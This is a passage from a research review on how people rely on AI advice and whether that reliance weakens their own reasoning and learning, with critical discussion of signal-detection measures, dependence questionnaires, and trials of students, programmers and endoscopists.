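| Shaw and Nave, Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4 | 72.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6 | 80.0 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2 | 57.7 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Berger and colleagues, initial disagreements | 34 | 20 | 0.4 | +0.6 |

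With 30 seconds per puzzle, people showed no ability to tell right replies from wrong ones. Berger's participants rejected most of the advice that contradicted them, while Shaw and Nave's accepted most of the advice they saw. Surprisingly, the last row shows that all groups except the one with pay and feedback were similarly bad at telling good advice from bad. The comparison is rough because Berger's figures cover only disagreements and average over datasets that varied a lot.

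Shaw and Nave hoped this study would help distinguish surrender from ordinary deference. They reasoned that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, seeing its errors should weaken the deference. Pay and feedback raised sensitivity from about 0.3 to 1.2 and barely changed the bias, which means people became more selective about when to follow the chatbot rather than trusting it less across the board.

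The gain in *d*′ doesn't necessarily mean that people examined the replies more closely. Someone who has solved the puzzle will accept a right reply and reject a wrong one without having to judge the chatbot. The same incentives made people much better at the puzzles without AI, so some of the gain probably came from people solving more puzzles themselves. That would still count against surrender, since it means they were thinking.

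Each participant also saw very few wrong replies, perhaps two on average in Study 1. Anyone who followed all of them has an *F* of 1, for which *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the number of yes responses and one to the number of trials. But it recommends estimating sensitivity over several test items. With so few trials per person, the values in the table describe groups and could hide large differences between individuals.

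The theory can also show when reliance is sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. The right threshold depends on how often the adviser is right and how bad each kind of mistake is. If the adviser is right half the time and the two mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is neutral (a bias of zero), so most of Shaw and Nave's participants were much too lenient with the chatbot they had. If the adviser is instead right 98 percent of the time, a person with a sensitivity of 1.2 does best with a threshold so lenient that they follow more than 99 percent of its wrong answers. The neutral threshold becomes best again only if accepting a wrong answer is 49 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That could be true when the question is about a drug dose, but it is unlikely when the stakes are as low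 as in a quiz.

Following the chatbot's answers 80 percent of the time is therefore a bad sign with one chatbot and a reasonable policy with another. Participants didn't know which kind they had, and most got no feedback to help them find out.

### Which mistake costs more?

Guo and colleagues object to calling every accepted error over-reliance, because this can lead to contradictory conclusions. For example, a person and an AI might disagree on 100 questions, with the AI right on 70 and the person right on 30. If the person follows the AI in 58 of the 70 cases where it is right and 22 of the 30 where it is wrong, they get 66 answers correct. They lose 22 answers by accepting the AI's errors and 12 by rejecting its correct answers, which suggests that they relied on it too much. Yet following the AI every time would have raised their score to 70.

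They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own. They then split the losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. In the example, a person who could sort the cases perfectly would follow the AI 70 times and score 100. If required to follow it 80 times, the same person would score 90. Reliance loss is therefore 10 points, and discrimination loss is the remaining 24 points between 90 and 66.

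Real cues rarely show people exactly when to follow an AI, so Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They express each loss in performance as a share of what that decision-maker could gain over the person or the AI alone, whichever does better. Their reanalysis of an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which used questions from a law-school admission test, found that people had followed the AI too often, as Bansal's team had suspected, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal from the same data they were judging, which can make it look too good, but they report that a more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

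Telling people to trust AI less addresses reliance loss, but it would have done little for Bansal's participants. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 to 3.8 points. But people rejected about the same share of wrong answers with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most of the advice is right, agreeing with the AI more often raises the share of appropriate decisions.

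### Beyond right and wrong answers

All of these measures need a question with a known answer and a clear moment of decision, and ordinary conversations with chatbots often have neither. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people go back and forth with a chatbot, keep some parts of a reply and drop others, and absorb its framing of a problem even when they reject its advice. If someone accepts a chatbot's argument for moving to another city but then decides to stay, it is unclear whether they relied on it.

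Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of a chatbot's text survives in a user's final draft, whether early suggestions anchor later decisions, and whether users click through to sources. The last is the most useful for detecting surrender because it bears directly on whether users scrutinise the answer. But click records miss the checks users make in their heads, and a click doesn't prove that the user read the page.

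One proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome when advice has no correct answer. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the chatbot and not getting the result one wanted, which depends partly on luck. A tenant who took sound legal advice and lost in court would have over-relied, while one who followed a bad tip and happened to win would not.

In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw recommends that researchers give participants a live chatbot they are free to ignore, and randomise the accuracy of its answers only on the item under study. Showing people a made-up "AI answer" hides whether they would have asked for one and what they would have asked. This is good advice, but the ambiguity of Study 1 returns if participants don't give their own answer before using the chatbot.

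### Measuring dependence

A study can't show that people depend on an AI just by finding that they often follow its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting the AI replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other.

Most attempts to measure dependence use questionnaires. *PAUSE* lists two as validated. Wu and colleagues published the first, the AI Dependence Scale (AIDep-22), in 2026. It has four factors, including one for cognitive dependence that draws on research into offloading. García Castro and colleagues designed the other, SAID, in 2025 for secondary-school pupils. Validation normally means that answers to related questions correlate with each other and that scores correlate with those on similar scales. This is useful, but it doesn't show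 that high scorers would do badly without AI.

The questions in *PAUSE*'s self-check begin "In the last two weeks, how often did you", because people describe specific behaviour more honestly than their character. About a third of the items in each area are reverse-scored, so that agreeing with everything doesn't produce a high score. Its designer, Mahbub Ul Alam, presents no evidence of reliability or validity and says the results have no diagnostic meaning. One item asks people to find the flaw in a research claim and gives the most points for offloading to those who accept the claim. It therefore gives the same score to someone who never learned to spot such flaws and someone who has lost the habit.

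Questionnaires about problematic gaming or phone use often measure signs of addiction, such as preoccupation, distress when access ends and failed attempts to stop. Failed attempts to cut down fit the definition of dependence, but other signs are harder to interpret when people use the tool for work. A translator might think about AI often, use it more every month and get irritable during an outage without losing any skill or wanting to stop. The usual objection to the addiction model is that a scale that counts such signs can classify heavy but harmless use as a disorder. A dependence scale for AI is more convincing if it gives most weight to unwanted use and to things the person can no longer do.

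People's reports of their own reliance are only moderately accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. These participants had only just used the system, and remembering months of chatbot use is presumably harder. Self-reports can also miss surrender, because people who don't notice that they have stopped checking can't report it.

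Usage logs don't rely on people's memory, but hours of use don't show what a person could do without the chatbot. The Offloading Score, by Padmakumar and colleagues, uses logs to reconstruct how someone would have done a task without AI, then estimates the share of the effort they handed over. Padmakumar's team validated it with 40 software developers. The score depends on how good the reconstruction is. A developer who offloads 90 percent of a job may also still be able to do it alone, and only an unassisted test can check that ability.

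No single method covers scrutiny, good judgement and dependence together. The table sets out what each one can contribute.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate on wrong answers | How often people end up agreeing with the AI's errors | Whether they thought about the answer, and whether they would have made the same error alone |
| Accuracy compared with a group without AI | The net harm or benefit of the advice | How people arrived at their answers |
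| Weight on advice | How far an estimate moves towards the AI's | Whether the advice deserved it |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Helpful and harmful changes of mind | Surrender by people who would not have formed a first answer |
| Signal detection | Ability to tell good advice from bad, separately from willingness to accept it | Whether that ability comes from checking the reply or from already knowing the answer |
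| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Which kind of mistake costs more | Anything without a measurable payoff |
| Option to answer "I don't know" | Whether advice makes people answer when they would otherwise decline | Whether answering was reasonable, given what they knew of the AI |
| Logs of questions, clicks and edits | Visible checking and copying | Checking in the head |
| Dependence questionnaires | Unwanted use and distress, as people see them | Habits that people don't notice, and actual loss of skill |
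| Unassisted tests | What people can do without AI | Whether they find it hard to stop using it |
| Brain recordings | Differences in brain activity during a task | Whether less activity means worse thinking |
| Classifiers run on chat logs | Signs of reliance or distress in very large numbers of conversations | What users think, and what they do after closing the chat |

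## Do people reason worse once the AI is taken away?

In several randomised trials, people who had just worked with an AI system did worse on their own than people who had worked without one. The gap tends to be largest among those who asked the AI for answers, and small or absent among those who asked for hints or explanations. There is far less evidence that AI takes away a skill people already had. The main evidence is a study that compared the work of 19 Polish doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI, without a control group.

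### What an unassisted test measures

Students might solve 90 percent of their practice problems with a chatbot, then only 60 percent of the test problems without it. That drop doesn't show that the chatbot harmed their learning, because they had its help during practice and the test may have been harder. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers randomly assign other students to practise without AI and compare the two groups' test scores. If the students who practised without AI score 70 percent, practising with the chatbot lowered scores by 10 points; if they score 50 percent, it raised them by 10.

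A low score can still mean different things, and a control group alone won't always separate them.

| Outcome | What happens | What a study would need to find |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term dip | People do a familiar task worse, or give up sooner, just after losing the AI | Their scores recover on a later unassisted test |
| Missed learning | People finish their practice without learning what it normally teaches | A control group with the same starting level improves more |
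| Loss of an existing skill | People get worse at something they could do before they relied on AI | Their scores stay below their own earlier level, while similar people without AI hold steady |

Failing to learn a skill because AI did the work does not by itself make someone dependent on AI. A student who never learned fractions because a chatbot did the homework has missed something important, but is no worse at fractions than before. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that records of everyday AI use mostly capture people using skills they already have. Whether they are building new ones is much harder to observe outside an experiment.

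### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". It then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, but wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

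The second trial used a similar design with 11 practice problems. The third replaced fractions with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. It had five practice questions before the three test questions. The table gives the results on the final three problems. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' average solve rates, divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

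| Trial | People analysed, AI / control | Solved, AI / control (%) | Cohen's *d* | Skipped, AI / control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 185 / 120 | 57 / 74 | −0.45 | 20 / 11 |
| 2, fractions | 308 / 277 | 71 / 77 | −0.20 | 10 / 7 |
| 3, reading | 85 / 83 | 76 / 89 | −0.42 | 8 / 1 |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but a weak participant with GPT-5 could pass that filter by copying. Together with an attention check, the filter removed 26 percent of the control group and 3 percent of the AI group, so the people left in the control group were stronger. The second trial fixed this with a short pretest that everyone took without AI. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did. Exclusions were then about equal, and the gap shrank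 from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions.

Skipped problems counted as unsolved, and extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in solve rates: 9 of the 17 points in the first trial, 3 of the 6 in the second and 7 of the 13 in the third. The rest comes from wrong answers. The difference in skipping in the second trial was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and people with something at stake might have kept going.

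After the second trial, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the test problems. The 27 percent who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, close to the control group's 77 percent, and the 12 percent who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89 percent. Liu and colleagues warn that the difference between asking for hints and asking for answers may not be causal. The people who didn't use the AI had practised alone, just like the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The pretest hadn't detected this, perhaps because its three problems were easy. The people who asked for hints may also have differed in this way from those who asked for answers.

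It is also unclear whether people in the trials got worse after using the AI or just missed a chance to learn. The control group got more practice, with corrections when they made mistakes, and one of the three fraction problems on the test was an exact repeat of a practice problem. People who had asked the AI for answers scored 11 points lower on the test than on the pretest, but the test was harder. The control group's score stayed level, perhaps because practice made up for the added difficulty. The people who asked for answers may therefore have missed that improvement without losing any skill.

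Everyone took the test immediately, so the trials can't show whether the deficit lasts for hours or days. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui that found lasting deficits among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did include a proper test beforehand. Its participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse in the last phase, but they too had chosen whether to ask.

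### Learning mathematics and learning to code

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in a large Turkish high school. It compared ordinary practice on material students were meant to be learning with practice using one of two chatbots built on GPT-4. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023.

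Students with the plain chatbot, GPT Base, did 48 percent better than the control group during practice but 17 percent worse once they lost access, according to the version of the paper titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The other chatbot, GPT Tutor, had safeguards to support learning, which largely removed the harm. The researchers assigned the chatbots, so differences between the students can't explain this contrast, though they might explain the one in Liu's second trial. The contrast is therefore the strongest evidence that the way an AI helps affects what people learn from it. The students were practising material from their current course, so the 17 percent gap is best read as missed learning.

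Adults learning a new tool for their work had a similar result. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All of them used the programming language Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, some with an AI assistant that could write the code and the others by hand. They then took a quiz without AI.

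The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the hand-coders 67 percent (*d* = 0.74). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most for checking an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic describes its result as "17% lower", meaning 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coders' score. The Turkish figure looks the same but is a proportion of the control group's score.

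Anthropic's researchers then watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Twelve people left most of the coding or debugging to it, and they averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz. Seven asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65 percent, almost the same as the group that coded by hand, and took no longer. The highest average, 86 percent, came from people who had the AI generate code and then questioned it until they understood the code, but there were only two of them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, the paper on the trial, notes that full delegation made people somewhat faster.

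Nobody in the trial knew the Trio library at the start, so they had no skill in it to lose. The result is a clear case of missed learning, although a quiz taken minutes later can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio.

### Ten years of homework

Experiments rarely last long enough to show how years of chatbot access affect students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) examines this using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. The main dataset covers 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025.

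The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot and have the answer in seconds. A graph problem requires reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over. If students had become quicker in general, or the courses had changed, times should have changed for both kinds. If students were using chatbots, only the word problems should have sped up, and only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The model is

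average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + *β* × (1 for word problems, 0 for graph problems) × (quarters since ChatGPT's release).

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that changes the whole platform at once. *β* then measures the extra change in time spent on word problems per quarter. For college students it was −0.0284, a fall of 2.8 percent each quarter, which compounds to 26.9 percent over eleven quarters. High-school students' time fell by 31.3 percent and middle-school students' by 9.0 percent. Fifth-graders, who are about ten years old, showed no detectable change. Older students do more of their work unsupervised, so one would expect this pattern if chatbots were responsible.

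Supervision also made a clear difference. More than 400 US colleges use an ALEKS test to place new students in mathematics courses, and some have staff watch students take it. Across 12.2 million responses, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems when they were unsupervised, but didn't fall when they were supervised.

The researchers measured learning with questions that the placement test assigns at random, about one in every 30. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly under supervision fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 60 percent right, they would drop to about 53 percent. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85 percent, which would take the same students to about 74 percent.

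The evidence on learning is weaker than the evidence on study time, which is strong. It rests on 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in the odds of a correct answer runs from 2 to 44 percent. The study-time data and the test data also come from different groups of students, so nobody has traced a student who skipped the work and later failed the question. Scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. The researchers argue that only AI use readily explains both changes, but the changes could have separate causes. Chatbot use during unsupervised tests would explain the rise, while a decline in reading ability among recent cohorts, for instance after the pandemic, could lower supervised scores on word problems more than on graph problems. The researchers found no sign that scores on the two kinds of problem were already diverging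 before ChatGPT, though with so few answers a modest trend would be easy to miss.

Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. They call the pattern a population-level indicator of cognitive surrender. That label fits the placement tests poorly, because a student who pastes in an answer to get through a test may have no view on whether it is true. It fits the homework better. The finding concerns missed learning, although the paper uses the word "retention". The study compared successive groups of students and didn't follow anyone who knew the material and then lost it. Rismanchian told FutureEd that the same might be happening in writing and science, which the study did not examine.

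### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), released in June 2025 by a team at the MIT Media Lab, is probably the best-known study on this subject. The team had 54 people write essays in three groups, one using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one using no tools. Each participant wrote three essays over several months while electrodes recorded the electrical activity of their brain, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The participants were mostly students from five universities around Boston and had 20 minutes for each essay, according to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*.

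Connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes were statistically linked, was strongest in people writing without tools and weakest in people using ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. None of these findings comes from a test of unassisted reasoning. They show that people who have a chatbot write for them do less writing and remember less of a text they didn't compose.

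In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and Kosmyna and colleagues report that their brain connectivity was reduced in the alpha and beta frequency bands. They interpret this as under-engagement, and the paper's title refers to the accumulation of "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticize the MIT study on several grounds in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that its design needs about 159 participants to be reliable. The MIT team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining how it chose them or making clear how it corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. The team also counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer such connections does not mean that a group's brains were less active overall.

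Two of the objections concern the fourth session. Participants wrote on prompts they had already seen, and no group kept its old tool, so the effects of switching tools are mixed up with those of familiarity with the prompts. The paper also says in one place that people who moved from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their essays more accurately than those who moved the other way, and in another place says the opposite. If the first version is right, the behavioural result of the unassisted test goes against the paper's conclusion.

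Even with perfect reporting, any difference between the groups might reflect practice, because the former ChatGPT users were writing alone for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had done it three times. Stanković and colleagues also note that search-engine users quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools, which does not fit well with the idea that more outside help always means more debt. Kosmyna's study is better evidence about what people do while they are using ChatGPT. It does not establish a dip, missed learning or a lost skill.

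### When AI supports learning

The wider research on students' use of AI is more mixed than the results so far, which might suggest that students should avoid it. Stanford University's AI Hub for Education reviews studies that can test cause and effect. Its review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found 20 such papers for the first edition in March. Students did better while they had AI, but the effects on tests without it were mixed. Tools that led students through the reasoning looked more promising than general-purpose chatbots.

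The November edition of AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) raised the number of studies to 52. Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) reports that some uses looked more promising than others, but almost all came with caveats. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Only five of the newly added studies of students took place in US schools, and the reviewers caution against generalising to American schools as a whole.

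Some summaries of the research are much rosier. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. All of them favoured AI in education, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, covers the same problem. Pooling weak studies doesn't correct their flaws, so a good randomised trial deserves more weight than these averages.

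Some individual results are positive. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who studied with a purpose-built AI learning system gained more on an immediate test than people who used a plain assistant (*d* = 0.56). The system's advantage over a chatbot acting as a teacher was smaller and could be due to chance. But both comparisons were between AI systems, so they can't show whether the learning system works better than studying without AI.

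In three of the studies described above, people who used AI in the best ways did only about as well as people without it. GPT Tutor largely removed the harm that GPT Base had caused. In Liu's second trial, people who asked for hints solved 76 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent in the control group. The engineers who asked only conceptual questions scored 65 percent, compared with 67 percent for those without AI. Using AI in these ways is still useful if it saves time or lets people attempt harder work, but these studies are evidence that it avoids harm, not that it improves learning.

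People may also differ in how much they gain from practising with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for signs of AI use in the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill. There was no such link among users who had reached the teams for two elite international contests. Among newer users who had reached one of these contests, a larger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with better results without AI. The researchers suggest that the qualifying rounds selected people who had learned from AI and filtered out those who had let it do their practice for them. This is plausible, but the study was observational, so it can't establish the cause.

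### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

To detect the loss of a skill, researchers need to study people who had it before they used AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the video during the examination. Doctors look mainly for adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality.

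*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Budzyń's team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding one were 31 percent lower.

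This result matters more to patients than a score on a fractions test, but the study design is weaker. It had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so detection may have fallen because the patients were different in the later months or for some other reason, such as the season. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in doctors, and treats this one as an early signal.

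A Norwegian trial has since looked for the effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. This is easier to record than adenoma detection but less well established as a measure of examination quality.

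| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was taken away, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. But the inexperienced doctors were still gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden some harm caused by the AI, and several of them did only a few examinations in the last phase.

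Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline may therefore last only while doctors use AI regularly and fade after they stop. Nobody has tested this by following the Polish doctors after they stopped using AI.

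The results of the two studies may also conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in odds runs from a fall of 24 percent to a rise of 12 percent. A 24 percent fall in the odds would have lowered their detection rate from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The trial found no deskilling, but it was too small to rule out a drop of that size.

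There is some evidence of the opposite effect in trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who had not. With only six doctors in the study, one or two unusually talented trainees could account for the difference.

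## Why would relying on AI weaken a person's own reasoning?

The best-supported explanation is that people who let an AI do the work miss the practice that would have built the skill. Researchers have also proposed explanations involving effort, confidence, trust, the way chatbots present their answers, and sycophancy. The explanations overlap, and most experiments can't separate them, because a person who leaves a problem unsolved may lack the skill, the confidence or the will to try.

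### Thinking takes effort

People tend to take the least demanding route that seems good enough, which psychologists call the "law of least effort". *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) applies this law to chatbots. A person's own quick guess sometimes feels shaky, and that doubt prompts slower thinking. A chatbot's reply reads as complete and well phrased, so the person may never feel that doubt.

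If this is right, people should check more when a mistake would have consequences for them, and less when an answer reads smoothly. Some evidence supports the first prediction. Pay and feedback led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more wrong answers, and Microsoft Research reports from survey data that people evaluate AI output more thoroughly when the stakes are higher.

The evidence on fluency is less direct. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people judged testimony by how confident the witness seemed, even when it contradicted itself. They also note that fewer than 1 percent of people who get a Google AI summary click through to check the source. But people who doubted the summary and didn't much care about the answer wouldn't click either.

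People may also skip checking because it isn't worth the effort. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a theory that people adapt to the incentives around them. On this view, students gain by delegating if their course rewards finished work and rarely tests understanding. An experiment could separate this explanation from the effect of fluency by presenting the same wrong answer in smooth and in halting prose. If checking takes the same effort in both cases and people still check the smooth version less, fluency itself reduces checking.

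### Borrowed confidence

Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident when they had a chatbot, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* uses this finding to explain why software teams may overestimate how well they understand their own code and notice too late that they no longer understand it.

However, someone can be confident in a chatbot's answer and still know that they couldn't have found it alone. To show that people misjudge their own knowledge, a study has to ask them what they could do without AI and then test whether they can do it.

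Choudhuri and colleagues review a study by Prather and colleagues in which students who used generative AI reported higher confidence and finished sooner, but had trouble debugging and explaining their own solutions. They also review one by Kreijkes and colleagues, in which secondary-school students who relied on AI-written notes thought a comprehension task was easier than students who wrote their own notes did, but remembered less. The ease may have misled them about how much they were learning. But beginners often overrate themselves without AI too, so it would be useful to compare predicted and actual unassisted scores both for students who had used AI and for those who hadn't.

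### Skills that go unpractised

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Machines take over the routine work and leave the exceptions to people, who then face the hardest cases without the practice that routine work used to give them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI.

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Margaret-Anne Storey describes a university course in which student teams built software quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking one team's product in unexpected places, and nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey argues that writing code by hand, even badly, forces a programmer to build at least a partial understanding of how it works. This is a single anecdote, and student projects ran into the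 same trouble long before chatbots.

The trials are better evidence. If missing practice is the problem, the harm should shrink when the AI makes learners do more of the work. That happened in the Turkish high school, where safeguards for learning largely removed the harm that a plain chatbot caused. In Anthropic's trial with programmers, the AI group did much worse on the quiz despite finishing only slightly sooner than the hand-coders, so less time on the task is unlikely to explain the gap.

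All of this concerns skills that people were still learning, rather than ones they already had.

### How much effort seems worthwhile

People could also keep a skill but become less willing to use it. Choudhuri and colleagues contrast a student who uses AI to get past one hard problem with a student whose routine use has made them generally unwilling to think hard about coursework. Instant answers have made effort seem less worthwhile to the second student. People like this would probably give up sooner, even on problems they can solve and on tasks they have never used AI for.

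Liu and colleagues' trials come closest to testing this. People who had just lost access to a chatbot skipped more problems than the control group, but this may be because they hadn't learned the method or were annoyed at losing the chatbot without warning. The difference was smaller in the second trial, where the control group lost its worked examples at the same moment. That fits the annoyance explanation, although the second trial's fairer exclusions could also have reduced the difference.

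A clearer test would change the type of task. After people did fractions with a chatbot, researchers could measure how long they kept working on word puzzles of a kind they had already shown they could solve.

### Does trust feed on itself?

Some researchers suspect a loop in which trusting AI leads people to use it more, using it more leads them to think less, and thinking less leads them to rely on it and trust it even more. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it, and three habits of thought in their coursework: reflection (monitoring their own understanding), the need to understand why something works, and critical thinking.

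The researchers fitted a statistical model in which trust affects use and use affects the three habits. Each coefficient is the expected change in one measure, in standard deviations, when the preceding measure rises by one standard deviation.

| Link in the model | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Trust to routine use | 0.64 |
| Routine use to reflection | −0.66 |
| Routine use to need for understanding | −0.21 |
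| Routine use to critical thinking | −0.41 |

The indirect link between trust and a habit is the product of the coefficients along the chain. For critical thinking, it is 0.64 × −0.41, or −0.26. Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more and reported less engagement. The pattern was the same among more senior students and those with more AI experience.

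Some of the paper's confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates, so its figures should be treated with some caution. The paper also concludes that trust affects the three habits entirely through use, which is hard to reconcile with its own data. It estimates that the relationship between trust and use has a strength of 0.73, between use and reflection 0.81, and between trust and reflection 0.84. If trust worked only through use, the last figure should be roughly 0.73 × 0.81, or 0.59, so something else probably connects trust and reflection.

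A larger problem is that the students were surveyed only once. The correlations would be the same whether trust affects use and use affects reflection, or the influence runs the other way. Students who dislike puzzling things out may turn to AI more often, and then come to trust it because they use it. A heavy workload could also both raise use and reduce reflection. More data from a single survey would not settle which of these explanations is true. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations. They also propose a "cognitive debt cycle", but did not test the part that loops back.

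Lee and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59 percent of them. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with odds about 30 percent higher.

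This may only mean that people trust AI with easy jobs, which need little critical thought. The analysis accounted for the type of task but not for how hard or important it was, and 55 participants mentioned trivial tasks as a reason for not thinking critically. General trust in AI was not linked to critical thinking, which fits poorly with a loop that begins with trust. Lee and colleagues suggest that the more specific question about confidence in the task captured its effect.

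The survey also didn't measure anyone's ability, so the headline of Al-Sibai (2025), *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, goes well beyond the data.

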